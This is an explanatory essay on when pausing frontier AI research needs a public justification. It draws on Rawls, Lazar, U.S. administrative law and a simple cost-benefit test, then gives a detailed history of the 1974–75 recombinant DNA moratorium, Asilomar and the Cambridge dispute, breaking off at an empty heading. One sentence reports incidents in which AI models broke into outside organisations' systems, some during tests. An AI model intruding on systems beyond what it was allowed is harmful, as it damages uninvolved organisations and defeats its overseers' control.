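# Public justification for pausing or restricting frontier AI research

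## What a public justification for a halt is, and who owes one

A public justification for a halt consists of reasons for stopping work, offered openly to the people the decision affects, in a form they can assess and dispute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work. Occasionally one of them stops part of it, or a government considers making them stop, and other people have to decide whether the reasons are good enough. Such halts predate frontier AI. In a 1974 letter, molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training of their own models.

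The effect of a halt depends on which stage of a model's development it interrupts. Developers begin with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. They then adapt the model to particular uses, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for completing tasks. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) describes the same sequence and adds the filters and interfaces around the finished product. If a company delays pretraining, the model does not exist yet. If it stops during RL, it still has a partly trained model, and if it cancels a release, its own staff may still use the finished model every day.

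A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as one training run, and whoever carries out the activity decides on it. A moratorium is a temporary stop to a kind of research across a whole field or jurisdiction, by agreement or by law. A restriction falls short of a stop. For example, a developer might withhold a model from general release or require new safeguards before work continues. People often call all of these a "pause," which can make consistent statements look contradictory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but also announced a delay to one of his company's training runs. He was rejecting something close to a moratorium and announcing a pause.

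### Motive, published reason and evidence

A company may stop a training run because it fears an accident or because it wants to look responsible to investors, and it may publish only the nobler reason. The evidence for that reason can be strong or weak whether or not the motive was sincere. Outsiders tend to guess at motives from circumstances, which rarely show what the motive was. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but that rise is consistent with almost any motive.

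American judges had to make the same distinction in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the census. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to include a citizenship question in the 2020 census. He said publicly that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The judges could compare that account with more than 12,000 pages of internal papers. The Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering the Act. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first approached two immigration and security bodies. Commerce Department staff then suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed interest only after the Secretary had personally contacted the Attorney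 General.

The Court sent the decision back for a genuine explanation because the only stated reason seemed contrived, but it did not rule that the question itself was unlawful. The majority accepted that officials routinely act for political reasons, and that a court may not reject an adequate stated reason merely because they also had unstated ones. Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point with two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He expected opponents of every significant policy to start alleging pretext.

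Both sides of that disagreement apply to AI. A safety reason can be good even if the developer also had a commercial motive, but a reason that played no part in the decision does not explain it. Critics can nearly always allege a commercial motive and will almost never have 12,000 pages to prove it, so it is usually more productive to check the published reason against the evidence. Developers publish some standard documents that help with this. A safety framework is a developer's policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, so readers can check whether a halt follows from it. A system card, published with a model, reports the model's tests and risks. A safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

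### Reasons owed by those who govern

Political philosophers have mostly written about governments' duty to give reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* defines the idea as a requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable or acceptable, in some sense, to everyone over whom they are supposed to have authority. The best-known version is in John Rawls's *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Because citizens of a free society will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, Rawls looks for reasons they can still offer one another. His criterion of reciprocity is that people exercise political power properly only when they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and also reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept them. It is not enough for others to understand the reasons, since, as Rawls notes, Servetus could understand why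 Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake.

Suppose a legislator proposes a moratorium on training larger models. Opponents who share none of her religion could accept an estimate of deaths or economic losses as a reason, but a conviction that thinking machines are an offence against creation would not be enough by itself. It is harder to say which opponents she has to satisfy, since most voters know little about how models work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes a long-running dispute about this. Some theorists ask what reasons people would have if they were better informed, and they disagree about how much better informed to imagine them. The more expertise a theorist imagines the public to have, the easier it becomes to call a decision justified even when hardly anyone has understood it.

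Rawls's duty is also narrower than people often assume. It is a moral duty, not a legal one, and it binds judges, officials and candidates for office when they address constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. It does not apply to universities, scientific societies and other associations, which Rawls places in the "background culture". It would therefore not bind a group of biologists writing to their colleagues or, it seems, an AI company. Even a statutory moratorium on one kind of research might not count as a question of basic justice.

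Lazar's account applies more widely, because it starts from power instead of the state. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and private companies have plenty of it. He thinks that when someone uses power to govern and the stakes are high, good results are not enough. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to act at all. Both conditions depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether the conditions are met. He gives the example of a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish cannot show that anyone appointed him. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable authority, however good its intentions.

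Lazar distinguishes a mere justification, which shows that an act was permissible, from an explanation of how and why it came about, and he thinks the political community needs the explanation. The explanation therefore has to cover the procedure, the evidence, and who decided, but not every technical detail of a model. Not everything has to be published, because some evidence about dangerous AI is an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. For the comparable problem of military secrets, Lazar proposes explaining them in a secure setting to elected representatives, who oversee such matters on everyone's behalf.

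Lazar considers the objection that people should care about getting the right decision, not hearing the reasons, just as a sensible patient takes the drug that works best even if nobody knows why it works. He replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have grounds to trust, and interests that patient and doctor share. A halt to AI research mostly lacks these. No trial can establish that a disaster would have happened without the halt, and a developer's interests only partly match the public's.

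Lazar argues that companies owe explanations if they govern by means of AI, but halting a training run may not count as governing anyone. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions, and his examples are systems already in use, such as content moderation and automated debt collection. A developer that decides which customers may use a powerful model for which purposes comes fairly close to that definition. By postponing pretraining, a developer exercises power over other people's prospects, but saying that it governs them requires extending Lazar's argument.

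### The rule that courts enforce

American administrative law imposes a legally enforceable duty comparable to the moral duties Rawls and Lazar describe. Pierce (2026) says in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that courts have applied this duty to agencies for over a century, and dates its demanding modern version to a 1983 Supreme Court decision. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The explanation can be clumsy, as long as a court can follow the reasoning. The U.S. Supreme Court (2016) held in *Encino Motorcars* that when an agency fails to provide even that much, its action is arbitrary and cannot carry the force of law.

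Courts also judge the agency on the reasons it gave at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943 and prevents lawyers from defending a decision with reasons devised later. The law article *Chenery Unmasked* argues that a flat ban goes too far, since it is sometimes sensible to rely on later reasons. Emergencies in AI research seem to be one such case. A laboratory that discovers a model misbehaving should stop it first and write the explanation afterwards. It can still date the explanation honestly and say which parts it learned later.

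How closely courts should review agency decisions is also disputed. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should defer more to an agency's discretionary choices but be stricter about whether it acted within the law. If courts did so, an agency with clear statutory power to order a moratorium would find its reasons easier to defend, while an agency without such power would have a harder time.

The rule applies only to agencies. Congress may pass a statute without stating a reason, and administrative law does not apply to a private company that stops its own work. A six-week halt could therefore require a reviewable explanation if a regulator ordered it, but not if Congress legislated it or the developer chose it.

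### Whether a private developer owes anything

A company that stops its own work coerces nobody, so many people will conclude that it owes the public no explanation. This view has some support in philosophy. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Public Justification*, a blog post introducing an encyclopedia entry on the idea, begins with theorists who make public justification a condition on state coercion. Firms also routinely drop projects without publicly explaining why. And a duty that arose only on stopping would be perverse, because the cautious developer would have to answer questions while its competitor continued without explaining itself.

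The perverse effect disappears if the duty comes from the risk to outsiders, which exists whether the developer halts or continues. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which models from several developers broke into the systems of outside organisations, in some cases during tests. Those organisations had not agreed to take part. Stopping also affects outsiders, because it may leave a less careful competitor in front and it postpones whatever medical or scientific benefit the model would have brought. On this view, a developer owes reasons whether it halts or continues, and one that continues owes at least as much justification as one that halts.

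Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming AI companies as a tier of risk, because they control large datacentres and can influence many millions of users. In HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he also says that the public has a right to know his company's thinking and actions. He is an interested party, and promising openness helps a company's reputation, but describing his own industry as a danger is not the most convenient argument available to him.

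The reply does have a limit. A chemical plant also imposes risks on its neighbours, and the usual remedy is inspection and liability, not a public justification from the plant's manager. The risk to outsiders therefore creates a duty to satisfy someone independent of the company, in more detail as the danger grows. Whether that has to be the general public probably depends on whether an inspector has the access and power to do the job. Without such an inspector, outsiders have to rely mostly on published reasons.

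### Seven questions

Even a long explanation can leave out what readers need to dispute it. Readers can find these omissions by asking seven questions, which work equally well for a decision to continue the research.

1. **What does the halt cover?** It might be one training run, a stage of training, or all work above some level of capability. The answer should include what carries on in the meantime.
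2. **What harm do the decision-makers fear?** Theft of a model calls for different measures from misuse by customers, or from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same.
3. **On what evidence?** A test result, an incident and a theoretical argument deserve different weight.
4. **How certain are they?** A range is more useful than an adjective, and it helps to know what finding would change their minds.
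5. **At whose cost?** Investors lose revenue, but customers and patients may lose something as well.
6. **What ends it?** An exit condition is the stated event, evidence or date that ends a halt. A bare date ends it whether or not anything has improved.
7. **Who checks?** Candidates include a regulator, a court, or an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside expert with employee-like access to the developer.

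### A simple test

Some of the answers are quantities, and a rough sum shows how they bear on one another. A halt pays if

(1 − λ) × Δp × H > c × T

Here Δp is the cut in the probability of harm if everyone halted, H is the size of the harm in dollars, and λ (lambda) is the share of that gain lost because others continue. On the other side, c is the cost of the halt per week and T is its length in weeks.

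In an invented example, Δp is 0.1 per cent, H is $10 trillion, c is $0.5 billion and T is 6. If everyone halted, the expected gain would be 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, and the cost would be 6 × $0.5 billion, or $3 billion. If λ is 0.5, the gain falls to $5 billion and the halt is still worthwhile. If λ is 0.8, the gain is only $2 billion and the halt is not worthwhile. The break-even point is λ = 0.7. Two people who agree about the danger, the damage and the cost could therefore still disagree about whether to halt, because they disagree about what competitors will do. The result is just as sensitive to Δp. If Δp is 0.01 per cent, the gain is at most $1 billion, so the halt is not worthwhile even when λ is zero.

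A published reason would have to include most of these quantities, or at least a range for each. The developer knows T and its own share of c better than anyone. It also holds the evidence on Δp, but it must explain what its staff will do during the halt, because waiting alone does not make a model safer. Six weeks spent on better security might make theft much less likely without reducing the risk of misuse. Outsiders can estimate H about as well as the developer can, though neither may be able to estimate it well.

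The value of λ depends on the harm. It is close to zero if the danger lies in a flaw peculiar to one developer's system, because that developer captures nearly the whole gain by stopping. If the danger comes from anyone reaching a certain capability, λ could be close to one, and it could exceed one if the halt hands the lead to someone more reckless. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests a high λ for the second kind of danger. He also believes that competitors copy responsible practices once one company has adopted them, and if he is right, λ falls over time. Nobody has measured either effect.

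The sum treats a dollar of loss as the same whoever bears it, so it doesn't show why a developer's own calculation can go wrong. Suppose the developer itself would lose $100 billion in the disaster (another invented figure). At λ = 0.5, its expected private gain from the halt is $50 million. If it bears the whole $3 billion cost, it will refuse a halt that is worth $5 billion to everyone combined.

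Frontier AI development also lacks the consent of the people it puts at risk. Lazar doubts that agreeing to a company's terms can legitimise its power, because one person's agreement cannot commit others to bearing the burdens, and because agreement counts only where there is a reasonable alternative. Someone who has never used an AI model has agreed to nothing and cannot opt out of a disaster. That person may think a developer has no right to expose them to even a small chance of death, even if the total benefits outweigh the harms. Researchers facing a moratorium can make the same kind of claim, that a net benefit from halting their work does not by itself give the state the right to forbid it.

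## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1973 to 1975

In 1974, molecular biologists asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments. They could only give reasons and stop their own work, because they had no power to forbid the experiments. Their moratorium lasted about seven months. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, has noted that people still call for a repeat of it whenever a new technology frightens them.

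### A monkey virus in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has joined from different sources, often different species. One kind of enzyme cuts the DNA at a particular sequence, leaving ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, and a second enzyme seals the join. To copy the result, the researcher can splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. The plasmid multiplies along with its bacterium, so a single cell can produce a vast number of copies of a foreign gene within a day. In the 1970s researchers usually used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories, strains of which also live in the human gut.

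Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to use it to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to do the reverse and copy SV40 genes inside *E. coli*, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. She described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack reminded him that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that he was proposing to put its genes into a bacterium that grows in people's guts. Unlike a spilled chemical, which becomes more dilute as it spreads, an escaped bacterium might multiply, and nobody knew what it would do to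 a person who carried it.

SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and the information available by 1973 on several million recipients suggested no change in their cancer rates. This offered some reassurance, but the recipients had received the virus itself, not a gut bacterium carrying its genes.

Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues, found that some did, and suspended the work before the end of 1971. Mertz had already told him that she would not continue with it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he stopped because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe. Berg later wrote that he had deferred the experiments until he could be sure there was no risk. Hardly any experiment could meet that condition, and his laboratory never resumed the original project.

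Berg's group missed a scientific first because of the pause. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, kept working with plasmids that contained no tumour virus. By October 1973 they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in *E. coli*. Berg had not known about the experiment and was upset. The pause still kept its safety benefit, because his competitors had chosen material that worried people less.

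Berg also organised a conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973, at Asilomar in California. It was smaller than the famous meeting there two years later, and nobody invited the press. The participants found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that he could not accept the deaths so easily, since the dead might have no connection with the research and would get none of the fame. Around the same time, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. According to Yi, all of them had been exposed, though none reported any illness.

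### From a show of hands to a letter in *Science*

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Someone called out that researchers could now combine any DNA. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs gave it about half an hour the next morning. Attendees who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem and agreed to publish the request.

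The Singer–Söll letter, published in *Science* that September, explained that researchers could now join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from bacteria. Its signatories expected the method to advance knowledge and perhaps medicine, but thought that some of the hybrids might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a study and did not propose a halt. The letter made public a concern that scientists in different laboratories had been discussing by telephone.

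The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. They included Watson, the virologist David Baltimore and Norton Zinder. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The group also discussed the frog experiment, which Yi treats as the catalyst for the moratorium, because if a bacterium would copy a frog's genes it would presumably copy dangerous ones. The seven drafted a letter. Four more scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, signed it, and the Academy's life sciences assembly endorsed it. They announced it at a press conference on 18 July, and *Science* published it on 26 July 1974.

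### The letter against the seven questions

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine co-signatories asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was building new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they had previously lacked. It also covered plasmids with combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics not found in nature. Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses, cancer-causing or not, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The signatories asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not necessarily defer, plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, since many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses.

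A working biologist could therefore tell fairly easily whether the halt covered a given experiment, but this clarity depended on the letter's exact wording. *Nature* dropped a word when it reprinted the letter, and Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public laboratory in London that studied gut infections, read the result as a ban on his life's work. He wrote in to say he wished the Americans had been less pompous.

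The signatories feared that new DNA could spread widely among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects. They reasoned that researchers copy recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, that strains of *E. coli* live in people, and that those strains exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The argument was specific enough for critics to challenge each step separately. Anderson and a British colleague later challenged the gene exchange step with experimental evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

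The signatories were blunt about the evidence, saying that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that there were few experimental data. The experiments they cited showed that the technique worked, not that it had hurt anyone. They gave no probability of harm and no estimate of how many people might fall ill, so a reader could not have put figures on Δp, the cut in the chance of harm, or on H, the size of that harm. I think many readers would have found the case persuasive for a reason the signatories left unstated, which is that a postponed experiment can still be done the next year, whereas an organism that has spread can't be recalled.

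They admitted that the halt would postpone, and perhaps end, some scientifically worthwhile experiments. They did not say who would bear that loss, and some Europeans suspected that it would fall on them. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans were setting up a closed shop. The colleague thought that the Americans had the first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Weissmann was unsure whether the charge was fair, but certain that the idea was around (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

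The signatories gave two versions of the condition for ending the halt. Near the start of their letter, they asked for it to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. At the end, they asked for it to last until there had been attempts to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. The second version is much easier to meet, because even a failed attempt at evaluation would count. The signatories didn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. In practice, that decision fell to an international meeting, which they wanted held early in 1975.

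For longer-term checking, they asked the director of the NIH, which paid for most of this research, to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules, and write guidelines. Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists everywhere observed it, and the National Library of Medicine agrees. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop his own Type 1 work and argued for tighter limits.

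If everyone complies, λ, the share of the benefit lost because others continue, is close to zero. Biologists probably found it easier to comply because their field was small and rewarded published work. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the result to get any credit, which would have exposed the breach. A company, by contrast, can profit from work it never publishes.

### Asilomar, February 1975

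About 150 scientists came to the second Asilomar conference, roughly 90 from the United States and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg took suggestions but chose the final list himself. He invited people for their expertise, not as representatives of organisations. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. When the scientists noticed the many microphones, they agreed that reporters could use recordings to write their stories but could not broadcast them.

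Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, says the discussions took place largely behind closed doors. Berg points out that more than a tenth of those present were from the news media and were free to report every quarrel afterwards. Both descriptions are accurate. The terms let the public judge the scientists' decision after it was made, but not influence it.

Baltimore opened by telling the participants that the hazards mattered more than the benefits, and that if they could not agree there was nobody else to turn to. On the second day, a panel on plasmids presented an elaborate classification of experiments. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, then led a session on what he called biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria and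 plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on walls and filters. Some of the virus specialists drafted a safer design overnight.

Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, also influenced the outcome by refusing to sign his panel's recommendation that most animal-virus work resume under existing rules. He was the only dissenter, and he wrote a minority report asking that such work wait until safer carriers existed. A day later the panel issued a new version that endorsed both physical and biological containment, and everyone signed it.

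On the third evening a group of lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the rules themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a provisional statement. The next morning Brenner forced a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and it passed overwhelmingly. Shortly before lunch, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and Cohen, who objected that he could not support wording he had not seen.

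### Containment matched to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced a yes-or-no rule with a graded one, under which experiments that seemed more dangerous needed stricter containment.

| Level of risk | Intended experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
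| Low | The organism is new, but the available information suggests it will not spread disease or alter its host's ecology appreciably | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | The organism could have a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt the environment | Gloves; negative air pressure; filtered vacuum lines; weakened bacteria and carriers |
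| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and carriers |

Three kinds of experiment stayed off limits: copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. Most work with animal viruses could go ahead only in bacteria and carriers shown to be unable to thrive outside the laboratory. Researchers were still developing these, so much of the Type 2 work was still effectively halted. The new condition for resuming it was clearer than the old one, because researchers can test whether a bacterium survives outside the laboratory.

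By the letter's own terms, the case for ending the moratorium was mixed. Scientists had made little progress in evaluating the hazards. Berg and colleagues conceded that little was known about how laboratory bacteria fare in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Some methods of preventing spread were established practice, while others were still only planned. But the scientists had agreed on how to work with a risk they could not measure.

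There was a good argument for ending the moratorium before everyone understood the danger. Fredrickson observes that some of the missing answers could only come from the suspended experiments, so a moratorium that waited for them might never have ended. Under graded containment, researchers could learn about the riskier experiments from the safer ones, and the statement's signatories expected to revise the categories up or down as they learned more.

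On the day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. When Philip Handler, the Academy's president, passed on the final text, he remarked that it was addressed only to "the cognoscenti in the field". That made it a poorer public justification than the 1974 letter. An interested layman could follow the letter's argument about gut bacteria, but would have struggled with the reasons for assigning a particular kind of virus fragment to the moderate level.

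### What the public reasons left out

Baltimore had announced at the start that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or the military uses of the technique. Brandt traces the public argument about altering human beings back to around 1960, when the geneticist Hermann Muller was promoting cloning as a way to multiply outstanding people. She concludes that Asilomar narrowed this argument to one about laboratory risks.

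The organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz. When one of the panel chairs asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, he offered to talk about eugenics and who controls the direction of research. They did not invite him. Mertz, whose experiment had started the affair, had come to think that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

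The public justification for the moratorium did not mention money either. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day manufacture insulin, and Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, saw a business opportunity in the article. Cohen filled in an invention disclosure on 24 June, about a month before the letter he signed was published. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their own claims, and in January Morrow wrote to Berg about it.

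On 10 February 1975, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers wrote a memo about the impression Stanford would make by patenting the work while advising other scientists to "go slow". According to a historian whom Yi cites, Berg feared that publicity about the patent might derail the safety discussions. Most people in the field did not learn of the patent application until after the conference, where Cohen refused to discuss it with a colleague who asked.

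This doesn't show that the safety reasons were a pretext. The halt covered some of Cohen's work on antibiotic resistance, and Berg, who led the halt, had reservations about patenting academic research. Reimers also faced a filing deadline. Cohen said that he would take no personal profit, and that the university had a better claim to the money than private businesses did. But the signatories were asking others to trust their judgement about which experiments to stop. Their readers would have wanted to know that two of the eleven had a connection to a patent application, especially readers in Zürich who already suspected the group of excluding outsiders. Economic self-interest was present in 1975, though mostly out of sight. Berg later argued that the Asilomar model would fail on today's controversies partly because economic self-interest so often affects them.

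In 2004 Berg wrote more candidly about another motive. He recalled that some scientists had come to see public debate as a great threat that might bring "debilitating restrictions or even prohibitions" on their research. The participants at Asilomar, he wrote, had a stake in setting the rules themselves. This helps to explain why the organisers wanted a technical agenda and an agreement by Thursday lunchtime, though it does not discredit the rules.

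### Safety alone

Critics objected to the narrow agenda during the conference. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signatories did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the technology wisely by themselves, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. They included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, so participants could hardly dismiss the objections as ignorance of biology, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter.

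Berg defends the agenda by arguing that human genetic engineering was still far off, while the health risks were immediate and the organisers had only a few days. He adds that compromise was possible because everyone present wanted the science to move forward. He thinks people disagree too deeply about embryo research for a conference to settle anything. His argument about the limits of agreement is convincing. The participants could barely agree about the safety categories, and a session on eugenics would probably have left them with no statement. Without an agreed way to end it, the voluntary moratorium might then have collapsed.

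The defence is weaker on who was invited. Berg could have kept the agenda to laboratory safety and still asked technicians, trade unions or neighbours of the laboratories to take part. Geneticists know most about how likely an organism is to escape, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk a laboratory cleaner ought to accept, which was the point Watson had made to Black in 1973. Outsiders would have found the science difficult, but the journalists seem to have followed it.

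Who had been invited mattered more once the NIH had adopted the statement. Rawls's duty does not bind scientists who only advise one another, but by the end of that week the invited group's advice had become a rule for federally funded research. The lawyers had warned the group that the public would insist on a say, and it did, through a vote by the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a series of bills in Congress. Narrowing the question had helped scientists reach a worthwhile agreement, but it postponed the wider argument. The questions about altering humans came back, most sharply with genome editing.

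Watson came to regret the moratorium. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him as calling it "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". The later record supports him on the danger. In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by what came afterwards, and this seems the right rule for judging the reasons given in 1974. The signatories claimed only that the risk was possible and unmeasured, and it was both. Watson's complaint has more force against the 1975 rules, because by then he and others were already arguing that the restrictions were excessive, and Anderson had presented his evidence on the laboratory strain, K-12. Fredrickson himself says the debate moved too fast for people to reflect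 properly on how unlikely K-12 was to become a dangerous germ.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, which compares the episode with efforts to make AI safe, Grace (2015) finds that the moratorium was of little use unless the feared danger was real, but that better physical containment was worth having anyway. Biochemists had begun working with viruses without a microbiologist's training in handling them, and the antibodies in the blood of Berg's own staff suggest that they needed it.

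## Cambridge and Congress judge the scientists' reasons, 1975 to 1979

The scientists at Asilomar wrote their reasons for resuming work mainly for other scientists. Over the next four years, a city council, a panel of local residents and several committees of Congress also examined those reasons. The council, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could ban the work in the city, and the mayor wanted the council to do so.

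### The rules that replaced the moratorium

The NIH took about a year and a half to turn the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Most members of the committee that drafted them were biomedical researchers, as Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute around Boston. An early draft drew many critical letters, most of them complaining that it was too lax. In December 1975 the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. The agency also discussed the issues at public meetings, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, a draft study of the rules' environmental impact. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the final rules, the NIH Guidelines, on 23 June 1976.

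The Guidelines kept Asilomar's graded approach and still prohibited some experiments. They assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4 (the strictest), and a level of biological containment. P3 laboratories needed roughly the same precautions as Asilomar's moderate level, such as negative air pressure, and P4 laboratories needed roughly those of its high level, such as air locks. For biological containment, an EK-2 system used a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory.

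Researchers who broke the Guidelines risked losing their NIH grants, but those working without federal money could ignore the rules. Maxine Singer, co-chair of the 1973 Gordon Conference, defended the Guidelines in a talk reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing record, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She said that some scientists had destroyed material they had made under the Asilomar rules because the Guidelines prohibited it. She also admitted that nobody could state the probability of the hazards or describe them precisely, so the committee had relied on judgement and consensus. This reliance on judgement made it harder to justify leaving the decisions to biologists alone.

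### Harvard's laboratory

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory inside its Biological Laboratories. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the plan in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice, which Scheffler quotes, mentioned "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA. Few people came. Harvard had met a requirement for its building permit, but a resident who read the notice would not have known there was anything to dispute.

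Several Harvard biologists objected. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe the university's internal review. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard", in which Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone was talking only about Cambridge. In an apparent attempt at reassurance, he said that people came to Harvard from all over, so an escaped organism would concern the whole world.

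One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed the article. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But his voters lived in East Cambridge, an industrial district where homes stood close to hazardous workplaces, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

Harvard approved the laboratory anyway. In The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*, the Harvard biochemist Walter Gilbert called the hazards "grossly exaggerated", though he conceded there were very few facts. With so few facts, the burden of proof mattered a great deal, and the mayor's assistant put it on the university.

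### Two hearings and a 5–4 vote

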